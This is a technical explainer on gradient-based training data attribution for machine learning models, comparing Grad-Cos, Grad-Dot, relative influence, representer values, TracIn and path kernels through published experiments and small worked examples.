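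In a deep network, the full gradient consists of the gradients of all the layers, so Grad-Cos is a weighted sum of one cosine per layer. Layer l has the weight

‖g_i^l‖ ‖g_t^l‖ / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_t‖),

where g^l is the part of the gradient that belongs to that layer. The last layer's cosine factorises as above, with h in place of x. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual factor matters for the whole network too. For each test photograph, they drew one training image from the same class and one from another class. Both Grad-Cos and the residual cosine tended to be higher for the image from the same class.

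### What the class and subclass tests measure

The factorisation weakens the evidence from the class test, because Grad-Cos uses the training labels and the test checks the label of the example Grad-Cos selects. A random choice among the training examples with the predicted label would always pass. The last-layer cosine uses no labels, so its lower success rate of 0.888 does not show that it is a worse measure of similarity. Restricting it to training examples with the predicted label would raise its success rate to 1.

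Hanawa and colleagues note that the residual cosine alone performs at about chance level on the subclass test, and they conclude that Grad-Cos needs the whole gradient to work. The conclusion is right, but the chance-level result follows from the design of the test. With only two classes, the two entries of a residual are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so the residual cosine is exactly 1 when two examples have the same label and −1 when they don't. It therefore cannot distinguish cats from frogs if both have the same label.

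In the subclass test for logistic regression, suppose the inputs have no negative entries, as with pixel values or word counts. Grad-Cos then equals the cosine of the inputs for training examples with the predicted label, and is zero or negative for all others. Any improvement over the plain input cosine therefore comes from the labels. Switching from the input cosine to Grad-Cos raised the success rate from 0.53 to 0.72 on news, from 0.81 to 0.87 on questions and from 0.31 to 0.39 on photographs.

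The MobileNetV2 results are better evidence that the gradient itself helps. On the class test with all ten classes, the last-layer cosine found an image of the right class almost every time, so adding labels could hardly have helped. On the subclass test, the last-layer cosine succeeded 32% of the time and Grad-Cos 54%. Labels probably can't explain that gap, so the gradients of earlier layers seem to contain information about subclasses that the last layer has largely lost. The all-layer cosine succeeded 71% of the time, which also suggests that earlier layers contain this information, but that the activations could provide it without any gradients.

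These tests also have a more basic limit. Hanawa and colleagues distinguish the faithfulness of an explanation, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, from its plausibility, meaning that it convinces a user. Only the randomisation test concerns faithfulness, and it requires only that the scores depend on the model's weights. The other two tests concern plausibility. Hanawa and colleagues justify them by arguing that people stop trusting an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, and a dog offered as evidence for a cat looks like a mistake.

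None of the three tests measures what a training example did to the model, and an example from one class can affect the model's predictions on another. Suppose a classifier labels a test photograph as a cat and puts all the remaining probability on deer. A training photograph is labeled dog, and the model again puts all the remaining probability on deer. The residual cosine is 0.5, so if the inputs are similar, a gradient step on the dog photograph lowers the loss on the cat photograph by making deer less likely for both. If the dog photograph had the highest score, the class test would still count it as a failure.

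The results therefore support using Grad-Cos to show users similar examples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* chooses Grad-Cos mainly because of the three tests, so that its top examples will make sense to a human. The results are a poor reason to use Grad-Cos to estimate causal effects, because gradient length affects what a training step does. Grad-Dot better predicts the difference between continuing to train a finished model with one example and without it.

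### Self-influence and wrong labels

A common way to find wrong labels is to score each training example against itself. With Grad-Dot, this self-influence is g_i · g_i = ‖g_i‖². Mislabelled examples tend to score high because the model usually gives a wrong label a low probability, which makes the residual large. With Grad-Cos, every example's self-influence is exactly 1. Deng and colleagues point out that Grad-Cos self-influence therefore detects wrong labels no better than random guessing.

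They tested this by flipping some of the training labels and ranking the examples by self-influence. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On handwritten digits, Grad-Dot did much better than chance with logistic regression and somewhat better with a small neural network. With a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it was no longer useful. Only TRAK did clearly better than chance on that network. TRAK compresses the gradients and, when multiplying two of them together, puts between them the inverse of a matrix computed from all the training gradients.

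In the worked example, self-influence under Grad-Dot is 0.1 for A, 2.125 for B and 2.25 for C. C, to whose label the model assigns a low probability, scores highest, but B scores nearly as high only because its features are large. A high self-influence can mean either a wrong label or an unusual input, so someone still has to inspect the example.

Dividing by the test gradient's length causes this loss, even though it doesn't change the ranking for a single test example. In self-influence, each example is its own test example, so this length varies from one score to the next. If we divide by only one of the two lengths, self-influence is ‖g_i‖, which ranks the examples in the same order as Grad-Dot.

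Grad-Cos can still help find wrong labels when some examples have labels we trust. A cat photograph labelled "dog" tends to have a negative Grad-Cos with correctly labelled cat photographs, just as C scores −0.707 with the test example.

### Relative influence

Long gradients cause a similar problem for the influence function. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observe that the training examples with the most influence on a prediction are often outliers or mislabelled, which makes them poor explanations. They separate an example's global influence on the model from its local influence on one prediction. Their relative influence scores measure an example's effect on the test loss while limiting its overall effect on the model.

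The form of the score depends on how we measure the overall effect. Giving example i a little extra weight moves the parameters in proportion to H⁻¹ g_i. If the limit applies to the distance the parameters move, the score is

g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_i / ‖H⁻¹ g_i‖.

The other version limits the average squared change in the loss. A small parameter change d changes the loss on example j by about g_j · d. Averaging the square over all examples gives dᵀ F d, where F is the average outer product of the gradients. If F is close to H, as it can be for a well-fitted classifier, inserting H⁻¹ g_i for d gives g_iᵀ H⁻¹ g_i, and the score is

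g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_i / √(g_iᵀ H⁻¹ g_i).

Hanawa and colleagues tested this second version. They also divided by the corresponding term for the test example, which turns the score into a cosine between H^(−1/2) g_t and H^(−1/2) g_i without changing the ranking. If we replace H with the identity matrix, both versions rank the training examples in the same order as Grad-Cos.

For the worked example, the cosine version gives 0.98 for A, −0.27 for B and −0.89 for C. Without normalisation, C's influence was three times as large in magnitude as A's (−1.05 against 0.35). With normalisation, A's score is slightly larger in magnitude than C's. B remains harmful because the inverse Hessian, not the gradient's length, reversed its sign.

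### Length and alignment in music models

If a few examples score high for every output because their gradients are long, dividing each gradient by its length should solve the problem. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* tested that explanation on four music generators with 0.4 to 3.3 billion parameters. The study fine-tuned each model on 30,000 ten-second segments of music, generated 480 pieces from 96 prompts, and scored every segment against every piece. It then put the scores for each piece on a common scale and averaged each segment's scores over all the pieces. This average is the paper's "global score" for the segment.

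They then compared the global score with the length of the segment's gradient and with the gradient's alignment, meaning its cosine with the average direction of the output gradients. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Model | Grad-Dot and length | Grad-Cos and length | Grad-Dot and alignment | Grad-Cos and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-S | −0.06 | −0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MusicGen-L | −0.06 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
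| InspireMusic-Base | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| InspireMusic-1.5B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The global score correlated only weakly with gradient length. The highest correlation for any method was 0.32, for TracIn, which sums gradient dot products from several checkpoints.

The correlations with alignment are less informative because, according to the paper, they largely follow from how the two scores work. Averaging Grad-Cos over all outputs gives g_i · d / ‖g_i‖, where d is the average of the output gradients after each is scaled to length 1. This is the alignment multiplied by ‖d‖, which is the same for every segment. Rescaling the scores for each piece changes the average only slightly. Grad-Dot still depends on the length of g_i, so its correlation with alignment need not be near 1. A correlation near 1 therefore suggests that the segments' gradients differed too little in length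 to change the ranking much.

The alignment reflects something real about the models, because their output gradients share a direction. The length of d was between 0.19 and 0.29. It would have been 1/√480, or about 0.05, if the 480 output gradients had all been perpendicular to each other.

As a result, normalising hardly helped. The global scores accounted for between 11% and 40% of the variation in Grad-Dot, depending on the model, and for almost the same shares in Grad-Cos. Chance alone would give 0.2%. High global scores also reflect an actual effect on the models. In all four models, removing the 3,000 segments with the highest global Grad-Dot scores and repeating the fine-tuning lowered the likelihood of the generated pieces by more than removing 3,000 random segments did.

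The difference from Hanawa and colleagues' classifiers may come from the losses. A classifier that fits most of its training data has very short gradients for most examples and very long ones for a few. The loss on a music segment combines the errors on hundreds of audio tokens, which probably makes the gradient lengths more similar. The study does not report how the lengths vary, so this is only a guess.

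Methods that put an inverse matrix between the gradients had much smaller global shares, 6% to 13% for LoGra (an approximation of the influence function) and at most about 4% for TRAK. The matrix gives less weight to directions common to many training gradients, which dividing each gradient by its length cannot do.

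## How is a representer value related to a gradient dot product?

A representer value is one training example's contribution to a test logit, and the contributions of all the training examples add up to the logit. For a given class, it equals a negative constant times the dot product of the last-layer gradients of the example's training loss and the test logit. Last-layer Grad-Dot uses the gradient of the test loss instead of the test logit, which combines an example's contributions for all classes into one score. The contributions add up exactly only if the training objective penalises the squared size of the last layer's weights and training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient of that objective is zero.

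### The classical theorem

The name comes from kernel methods, which make predictions from similarities between inputs. In these methods, a kernel k(x, x′) is the dot product of two feature vectors, φ(x) · φ(x′), which may have infinitely many entries. The model is f(x) = w · φ(x). Training looks for the weights w that minimise a loss on the training predictions plus a penalty on the length of w. The representer theorem states that the solution is a weighted sum of kernel evaluations at the training points:

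f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x).

In *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (2001), Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola credit the original result to Kimeldorf and Wahba, who proved it in 1971 for squared error and a penalty proportional to the squared length. The 2001 version allows any loss that depends on the model only through its training predictions, and any penalty that strictly increases with the length.

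The proof of the representer theorem splits w into a weighted sum of the training feature vectors and a remainder v that is perpendicular to all of them. Because v · φ(x_i) = 0 for every training point, v has no effect on the training predictions or the loss. But a nonzero v makes w longer, which increases the penalty, so v must be zero at the minimum. The theorem was useful for computation because it reduces a search over infinitely many weights to a search over one number per training example.

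Whether the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' features depends on the penalty. Suppose the only training example has features (2, 1). Penalising the squared length gives weights that are a multiple of (2, 1). Penalising the sum of the absolute weights puts all the weight on the first feature, because a unit of weight there changes the prediction twice as much as on the second, and the result is not a multiple of (2, 1). *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) extends representer values to models with other penalties.

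### The version for neural networks

A deep network doesn't fit the classical theorem, because it learns its own features and training rarely finds a global minimum. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoid both problems by considering only the last layer and requiring only a stationary point. Their objective is

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i + λ‖W‖²,

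where ℓ_i is the loss on training example i and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared last-layer weights. The derivative of ℓ_i with respect to W is r_i h_iᵀ, and the derivative of the penalty is 2λW. At a stationary point, the total derivative is zero:

(1/n) Σ_i r_i h_iᵀ + 2λW = 0.

Solving for W gives

W = −(1/(2λn)) Σ_i r_i h_iᵀ = Σ_i α_i h_iᵀ, with α_i = −r_i/(2λn).

Multiplying both sides by the test example's feature vector gives its logits:

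W h_t = Σ_i α_i (h_i · h_t).

Each α_i is a vector with one entry per class. The representer value of example i for class j is entry j of α_i times h_i · h_t. Only the similarity h_i · h_t depends on the test example.

The proof uses only the derivative with respect to W, so the earlier layers don't need to have converged. If the last layer has an unpenalized bias, it is added to the sum, like the offset in an extended version of the theorem by Schölkopf and colleagues.

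### Excitatory and inhibitory examples

Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory for a class if its representer value is positive, because it raises that class's logit, and inhibitory if the value is negative.

With cross-entropy on the labels, a residual is negative only at the example's own label, so the coefficient for class j is positive if example i has label j and negative otherwise. In many networks, h is the output of a ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero, so h_i · h_t is never negative. A training example can then be excitatory for class j only if its label is j, and inhibitory only if it has another label.

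The size of a representer value is more informative than its sign. A training example strongly inhibits class j if it has a different label, the model still gives it a substantial probability of being class j, and its features are similar to those of the test example.

### From representer values to Grad-Dot

Test logit j is row j of W times h_t, so its gradient with respect to W has h_t in row j and zeros elsewhere. Its dot product with the training gradient r_i h_iᵀ is r_ij (h_i · h_t), where r_ij is entry j of r_i. If z_tj is the test logit for class j, the representer value of example i is therefore

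−(1/(2λn)) ∇_W ℓ_i · ∇_W z_tj.

To get from the logits to the test loss, we multiply the value for each class by r_tj, the derivative of the test loss with respect to that logit, and add the results:

Σ_j r_tj α_ij (h_i · h_t) = −(1/(2λn)) (r_i · r_t)(h_i · h_t).

Without the constant, the product on the right is last-layer Grad-Dot, whose cosine version appeared in the previous section. The minus sign appears because a representer value measures a rise in a logit, whereas a positive Grad-Dot means a fall in the loss.

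The constant corresponds to a step size. Logits are linear in W, so one gradient step on example i, applied only to W with step size 1/(2λn), changes the test logits by exactly the example's representer values. Starting from zero and adding one such step for each of the n training examples gives the trained W, provided every gradient is taken at the trained weights.

A ridge regression with one weight θ illustrates the difference. The model predicts θh, the loss is ½(θh − y)², the penalty is λθ² with λ = 0.25, and the two training points (h, y) are (1, 3) and (2, 1.5). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives 3θ − 3 = 0, so θ = 1. Because 2λn = 1, each training point's coefficient is minus its residual. The test example has h_t = 1 and target 0.5, so its residual is 0.5.

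| Training point | Residual | Representer value | Grad-Dot | Prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.6 |
| (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The representer values add up to the prediction, 2 − 1 = 1. The test target is below the prediction, so the first point is harmful because it raises the prediction, and the second is helpful because it lowers it. The representer values don't depend on the test target, but the Grad-Dot scores do. They would be 2 and −1 with a target of 2, and both would be zero with a target of 1.

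The last column gives the prediction after removing a point and refitting, with the other point's weight and the penalty unchanged. Removing the first point lowers the prediction by only 0.4, although its share is 2, and removing the second raises it by only 0.5, although its share is −1. Refitting changes the remaining point's residual, so that point's share changes as well. A representer value therefore measures a point's share of the existing prediction and doesn't predict the result of retraining without that point.

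### When the test loss is flat

Yeh and colleagues consider it an advantage that representer values don't depend on the test loss. On CIFAR-10, they found that the influence function gave every training example a score of exactly zero for over 300 of 1,000 test images, while representer values were well away from zero. On a small two-dimensional dataset with widely separated classes, they also found zero influence for all training points but nonzero representer values.

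Grad-Dot has the same property, because it also contains the test residual. If the model gives the test label a probability of almost 1, no training step can lower the test loss much, so a score near zero is correct, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where the confident prediction came from. Dividing by the length of the test gradient, as Grad-Cos does, makes tiny scores usable, but it cannot recover a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero. Using the gradient of a test logit instead of the test loss avoids the problem, with or without the representer theorem.

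### The penalty and convergence

Unlike Grad-Dot, representer values require a penalty, and they depend strongly on its size. In the ridge regression, the solution is θ = 3/(2.5 + 2λ), which gives these values for the same test input:

| λ | Prediction | Value of (1, 3) | Value of (2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 45.2 | −44.0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.083 |

With a small penalty, the shares are huge and almost cancel. A large penalty lowers the prediction for the second point below its target, so that point changes from inhibitory to excitatory.

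Incomplete convergence also causes errors. If the objective still has a gradient G with respect to W, the logits are

W h_t = Σ_i α_i (h_i · h_t) + G h_t/(2λ).

At λ = 0.001, this multiplies the remaining gradient by 500. In the ridge regression with λ = 0.25, stopping at θ = 1.1 instead of 1 gives shares of 1.9 and −1.4, which add up to 0.5, less than half the prediction. Yeh and colleagues therefore keep optimising the last layer after ordinary training, using a more precise method such as gradient descent with line search.

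*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, suggests that the representer method could count as intrinsic, meaning that it relies on how the model was built, because it depends on a regularised last layer. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so the point where its updates average to zero is generally not a stationary point of the penalised objective.

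### Refitting a finished model

Many finished models were trained without the penalty. Retraining them with one could produce a model that behaves differently. Yeh and colleagues instead keep the features fixed and refit the last layer with the penalty, using the original model's output probabilities as the targets. Let p_i be the refitted model's probabilities for example i and p̂_i the original model's. The residual is then p_i − p̂_i, and the coefficient is

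α_i = (p̂_i − p_i)/(2λn).

The training label no longer appears in the formula, and the coefficient measures the remaining mismatch between the refitted and original models. Suppose the original model has memorised a cat photograph with the wrong label "dog" and gives that label a probability of 0.99, while the refitted model gives it 0.97. The coefficient for "dog" is then 0.02/(2λn), the same as for a correctly labelled dog photograph with the same two probabilities. The penalty shrinks the weights, so the refitted model is usually less confident than the original, and the coefficient tends to be positive for the class that the original model favoured.

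These representer values correspond to a last-layer Grad-Dot at the refitted weights, with the original model's probabilities in place of the training labels.

To check the refit, Yeh and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.001, which took less than a minute. The correlation between the actual output probabilities and those computed from the sum of representer values was almost 1 on both training and test images. But most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation is weak evidence about uncertain predictions.

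A correct sum also doesn't show that the individual shares are meaningful, because other shares can have the same sum. In the ridge regression, coefficients of 2 and −0.5 give θ = 1, but so do 1 and 0, or 0 and 0.5. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, show that this happens whenever the matrix of kernel values between training points maps some nonzero vector to zero, because adding that vector to the coefficients leaves every prediction unchanged. They use the coefficients from the loss derivative because these can be clearly interpreted as the sensitivity of the loss to each prediction.

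### The experiments of 2018

Yeh and colleagues first tested whether representer values help find wrong labels. They flipped 40% of the training labels for CIFAR-10 automobiles and horses and trained a logistic regression, which reached a test accuracy of only 0.55. A simulated user then inspected the training images in order of the size of the coefficient for their given label, corrected the wrong ones and retrained. On average over five random splits, the user found as many wrong labels in this order as with the influence function, and test accuracy was higher after retraining. Both methods did better than inspecting the images in random order.

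But the size of that coefficient is (1 − p)/(2λn), where p is the probability of the given label. Sorting by it gives the same order as sorting by training loss, so the test doesn't show any benefit from the decomposition itself. In the first worked example, C (1 − p = 0.75) would have a much larger coefficient than B (0.25) or A (0.1), whereas B's Grad-Dot self-influence was almost as high as C's.

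A penalised logistic regression can't fit so many wrong labels, so the loss on mislabelled examples stays high, whereas a large network can memorise them. In more recent tests by Deng and colleagues, most scores failed on the larger network.

The second experiment used the image classifier ResNet-50 on animal photographs. The model misclassified 15 of 181 test antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for all 12. They showed antelopes next to other animals, such as an elephant or a zebra, and were labeled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues conclude that these labels taught the model to suppress the antelope class when an image contains a small antelope and a larger object. This is plausible, but testing it requires a comparison with the 166 antelopes that the model classified correctly. If the same four images are also the most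 inhibitory for those, they don't explain the mistakes.

The third comparison measured running time. Scoring all training examples for one CIFAR-10 test image took 267 seconds on average with the influence function and 0.1 seconds with representer values, after a single refit of 7 seconds. On the animal photographs, the influence function took 173 seconds and representer values took 0.19 seconds, after a refit of 12 seconds.

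Faster ways to compute the influence function have since made this gap less important. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports that the computation took less than 0.01 seconds per test sentence for the last layer of a BERT classifier, but about five minutes for the top five layers. The music study in the previous section used one of the faster methods, LoGra, on much larger models. Speed is also no reason to prefer representer values to last-layer Grad-Dot, which needs only the residuals and the same feature dot products.

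### Similar rankings within a class

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, identify two problems with refitting. One is that the explanation depends on the choice of λ, which has nothing to do with the original model. When they refitted an image classifier with λ set to 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1, three different training images ranked first for the same test photograph.

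They also found that four different test photographs with the same predicted class had the same top three training images in the same order. The formula explains why. The representer value for class j is

α_ij ‖h_i‖ ‖h_t‖ cos(h_i, h_t).

For a fixed test example, ‖h_t‖ doesn't affect the ranking. If test examples of one class have similar feature vectors, the cosine hardly changes between them, and the ranking depends mainly on α_ij ‖h_i‖. The size of this product is the length of row j of the training gradient divided by 2λn. Representer values therefore favour training examples with long gradients, as Grad-Dot did in the tests by Hanawa and colleagues. This also weakens the antelope result, because the same four images could appear for every antelope regardless of the mistake.

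The alternative proposed by Sui and colleagues starts from the original last layer W, where the average loss gradient should be close to zero. They take one small step that increases the loss, which gives nearby weights W*, and then expand the average gradient around W*. If H is the Hessian of the average loss with respect to the last layer at W*, the original weights are approximately

W ≈ W* − (1/n) Σ_i H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(W*).

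This is a Newton step, a gradient step corrected for curvature, from W* back to W. Multiplying by h_t and dividing the W* term equally among the n examples gives a sum over training examples:

W h_t ≈ Σ_i (1/n) [W* h_t − (H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(W*)) h_t].

This method requires no penalty or refit. The first term is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends only on the second, which is the influence function applied to a test logit instead of the test loss. Sui and colleagues also write each training example's share as a coefficient times h_i · h_t, but this doesn't hold in general because the inverse Hessian mixes the features.

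The equal division also changes what the signs mean. Without a penalty, the ridge regression has θ = 1.2. Starting from θ* = 1.1, the method gives the two points shares of 0.93 and 0.27 at h_t = 1, which add up to 1.2. The second share is positive even though that point pulls the prediction down. Subtracting the equal part of 0.55 from each share gives 0.38 and −0.28, which have the correct signs.

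In their tests, the method gave different explanations for different test images in the same class. The top three images for one photograph stayed the same for step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.01. The gains in finding wrong labels were small. After inspecting 40% of the training data, the simulated user found about 60 more wrong labels (3%) on CIFAR-10 than with the original representer values, and about 35 more (1%) on film reviews.

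### Grad-Dot as a generalised representer

Tsai and colleagues treat representer values as one case of a broader class of scores, which they call generalised representers. For a model with a single output, these have the form

score(i, t) = α_i K(x_i, x_t).

The global importance α_i doesn't depend on the test example, and the kernel K measures similarity. They derive this form from five axioms:

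- A training example with no effect on itself has no effect on any other input.
- If two training examples each affect themselves and the first has no effect on the second, the second has no effect on the first.
- Multiplying the scores around a loop of training examples gives the same product in both directions.
- The score changes continuously with the test input.
- For any set of training examples, the matrix of their scores for each other has a determinant of at least zero.

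The last axiom is stricter than the derived form. For a single example, it requires the example's score for itself to be non-negative. Representer values have the derived form but can violate this axiom. In the ridge regression with λ = 0.25, the second point's representer value for itself is −0.5 × 4 = −2.

Another axiom, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the model's output. Representer values satisfy it at a stationary point, but last-layer Grad-Dot scores add up to −2λn r_t · W h_t there instead. In the ridge regression, that sum is −0.5, while the prediction is 1.

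Several scores for a single test output fit the scheme. In the table, f is the output and A is the second derivative of the penalised ridge objective, with A = 3 in the example.

| Score | Global importance | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Representer value | −r_i/(2λn) | h_i · h_t |
| Grad-Dot with the output gradient | −r_i | ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_t) |
| Influence on the output | −r_i | ∇f(x_i)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(x_t) |
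| Effect of including a point in the ridge regression | −r_i/(n − h_i²/A) | h_i h_t/A |

The kernel in the second row is the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner-product kernel of Charpiat and colleagues. Ordinary Grad-Dot, which uses the gradient of the test loss, multiplies the score in that row by −r_t. That factor depends on the test example, so it can't be part of the global importance. But if K can compare labelled examples instead of inputs alone, g_i · g_t is itself a kernel, and Grad-Dot has a global importance of 1 for every training example. The Grad-Cos ranking uses the same kernel with a global importance of 1/‖g_i‖.

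The last row gives exactly the changes of 0.4 and −0.5 from the removal test above. Representer values and the exact effects of removal are both products of an importance and a kernel, so whether a score predicts retraining depends on which importance and kernel it uses.

Tsai and colleagues compared these choices on two-class tasks with small convolutional networks. They removed up to 10% of the training examples, starting with those scored as most harmful to a test prediction, then retrained and measured the average rise in the prediction score. With the global importance held fixed, switching from the last-layer kernel to the neural tangent kernel increased this average from 2.26 to 3.26 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.34 to 2.08 on toxic comments. The switch made almost no difference on handwritten digits (3.44 and 3.52).

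Tsai and colleagues also compared ways of computing the importance while keeping the neural tangent kernel fixed. On CIFAR-10, residuals from a model refitted to the original outputs gave 2.27, the original model's residuals on the labels gave 2.81, and the sum of each example's residuals over the training steps gave 3.26. They suggest that loss gradients become less informative once training has converged.

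## How does a score from one checkpoint relate to a whole training run?

The sum of the one-step predictions over a training run approximates the total fall in the test loss. A training example's TracIn score is the sum of the terms from the steps that used it. Grad-Dot is TracIn computed from only the last checkpoint, so it can miss an example's effect earlier in training. Neither score equals the effect of removing the example, because later training steps shrink or enlarge the effects of earlier ones.

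### Adding up the steps

Suppose a model trains on one example at a time, and θ_k are its parameters before step k. The total fall in the test loss over T steps is the sum of the falls at the individual steps:

ℓ(t; θ_0) − ℓ(t; θ_T) = Σ_k [ℓ(t; θ_k) − ℓ(t; θ_{k+1})].

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, group these terms by training example. The idealised TracIn score of example i is the sum over the steps that used i, so the scores of all training examples add up to exactly the total fall. Replacing each term with its first-order prediction gives

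TracIn(i, t) = Σ_k η_k g_i(θ_k) · g_t(θ_k), over the steps k that used i.

Few models train on one example at a time, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call unrealistically slow. The idealised score doesn't extend to batches, because there is no obvious way to divide the fall in test loss at a step among the examples in the batch. The first-order score does extend to batches, with each of the b examples getting 1/b of its own dot product. Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in test loss at individual steps for a small network trained on handwritten digits.

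A model with one weight θ illustrates the sum. It predicts θh and has the loss ½(θh − y)². The only training example and the test example both have h = 1 and y = 1. If θ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, each step multiplies the residual θh − y by 0.9, and 50 steps lower the test loss from 0.5 to almost zero. The idealised score is therefore 0.5. The first-order sum is 0.526, which is slightly too high because the loss is convex.

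Suppose the training set contains two copies of this example and the steps alternate between them. The idealised scores are 0.276 for the copy that goes first and 0.224 for the other. Removing one copy, along with its 25 steps, would raise the final test loss by only 0.0026, because the model would learn the same thing from the other copy. Pruthi and colleagues see this as a weakness of leave-one-out scores, which can be near zero for every copy of an influential example. But 0.0026 correctly measures the effect of removing one copy. TracIn instead divides the loss reduction from one particular run among the training examples, so its scores depend on which copy went first.

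### From every step to a few checkpoints

Computing the full sum requires the parameters at every step and a record of each batch. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a few saved checkpoints θ_c:

TracInCP(i, t) = Σ_c η_c g_i(θ_c) · g_t(θ_c).

The derivation assumes that between checkpoints, training visits each example once and the step size stays constant. Each checkpoint represents the steps just before it. With only the last checkpoint, the sum has one term, which is Grad-Dot times the step size. Wei and colleagues therefore describe Grad-Dot as a special case of TracIn.

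The table shows the error this introduces in the one-weight example, with a single copy of the training example. Each checkpoint's dot product counts once for every step it represents.

| Score for the training example | Value |
|---|---|
| Idealised TracIn | 0.500 |
| First-order sum over all 50 steps | 0.526 |
| Five checkpoints, one after every ten steps | 0.138 |
| Last checkpoint, standing for all 50 steps | 0.0001 |

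Even five checkpoints capture only about a quarter of the fall, because the gradients shrink quickly and each checkpoint comes after the steps it represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their digit network. Scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training correlated better with the full first-order sum than scores from the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints raised the correlation, especially when they came from periods when the loss was falling quickly. Pruthi and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. They also warn that the final model alone could give noisy results.

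The highest-scoring examples can also differ between checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels and looked at the 10% of training images with the highest self-influence. This group contained more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint, and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th. The researchers suggest that the network learns different classes at different times.

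Using several checkpoints probably helps find wrong labels because a large network eventually memorises them. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and ranked the images by self-influence in the last layer, using every 30th checkpoint. The first 20% of this ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for the influence function and for representer values. By the end of training, the network fitted 99.6% of the training labels, so it had learned nearly all the wrong ones and their final residuals were small. The ranking also used checkpoints from before the network had memorised these labels. But the three scores differ in more than the number of checkpoints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several.

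### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, adds up changes in the network's output instead of the test loss. Take a network f with a single output, trained by gradient descent on the sum of the training losses. If the steps are infinitely small, the parameters move by −Σ_i r_i ∇f(x_i) ds in a short time ds, and the output at a test input x changes by the dot product of this movement with ∇f(x). Adding up the changes along the training path gives

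f_final(x) = f_initial(x) − Σ_i ∫ r_i ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x) ds.

The trained output is thus the initial output plus a contribution from each training example. Unlike the representer decomposition, this one covers all the layers and doesn't require a penalty or convergence, but it does require the residuals and gradients from the whole training run.

To make the formula look like a kernel machine, Domingos separates the residuals from the gradients. The path kernel is the integral of the dot product alone:

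P(x, x_i) = ∫ ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x) ds.

The output is then f_initial(x) + Σ_i a_i P(x, x_i), where a_i is the average of −r_i along the path, weighted at each moment by the dot product.

The objection is that this weighting depends on the test input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has one fixed coefficient per training example. Suppose a training example's residual is −1 in the first half of training and −0.1 in the second, and each half lasts one unit of time. For one test input, the dot product with this example is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. For another, it is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The path kernel is 1 for both inputs, but a_i is 1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second. Domingos concedes this dependence in a remark after the theorem. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) calls it a matter of discussion whether such models are a more general class than kernel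 machines.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) reply in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* with a version that has fixed coefficients and also works for steps of ordinary size. For each step, they hold the training gradients at their starting values, because those determine the update, and average the test gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. The resulting sum is exact. In the one-weight example, the same averaging lowers the first-order sum from 0.526 to exactly 0.5.

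Bell and colleagues treat the softmax and the logarithm as part of the network, so its outputs are log-probabilities. The derivative of cross-entropy is then always −1 with respect to the label's output and 0 with respect to every other output, so the coefficients stay constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if the softmax is treated as part of the loss, or if the loss is squared error, whose derivative changes with the predictions. They also need the untrained network to give the same output for every input, so they set the last layer's weights to zero before training.

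This answers the objection for classifiers, but it moves the changing residuals into the kernel, because the gradient of a log-probability contains the residual. For the test label, the log-probability gradients are the loss gradients with the opposite sign, and the formula becomes TracIn with an averaged test gradient. This resembles Grad-Dot written as a generalised representer, where the gradient dot product was the kernel and every training example had the same importance. For attribution, the dispute matters mainly if a single importance number is needed for each training example, since the contributions to a given output add up either way.

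The size of the steps matters in practice. In tests with a convolutional network for handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues had to evaluate the test gradient at many points along each step, rather than at one point as in the earlier approximation, to match the network's predictions closely.

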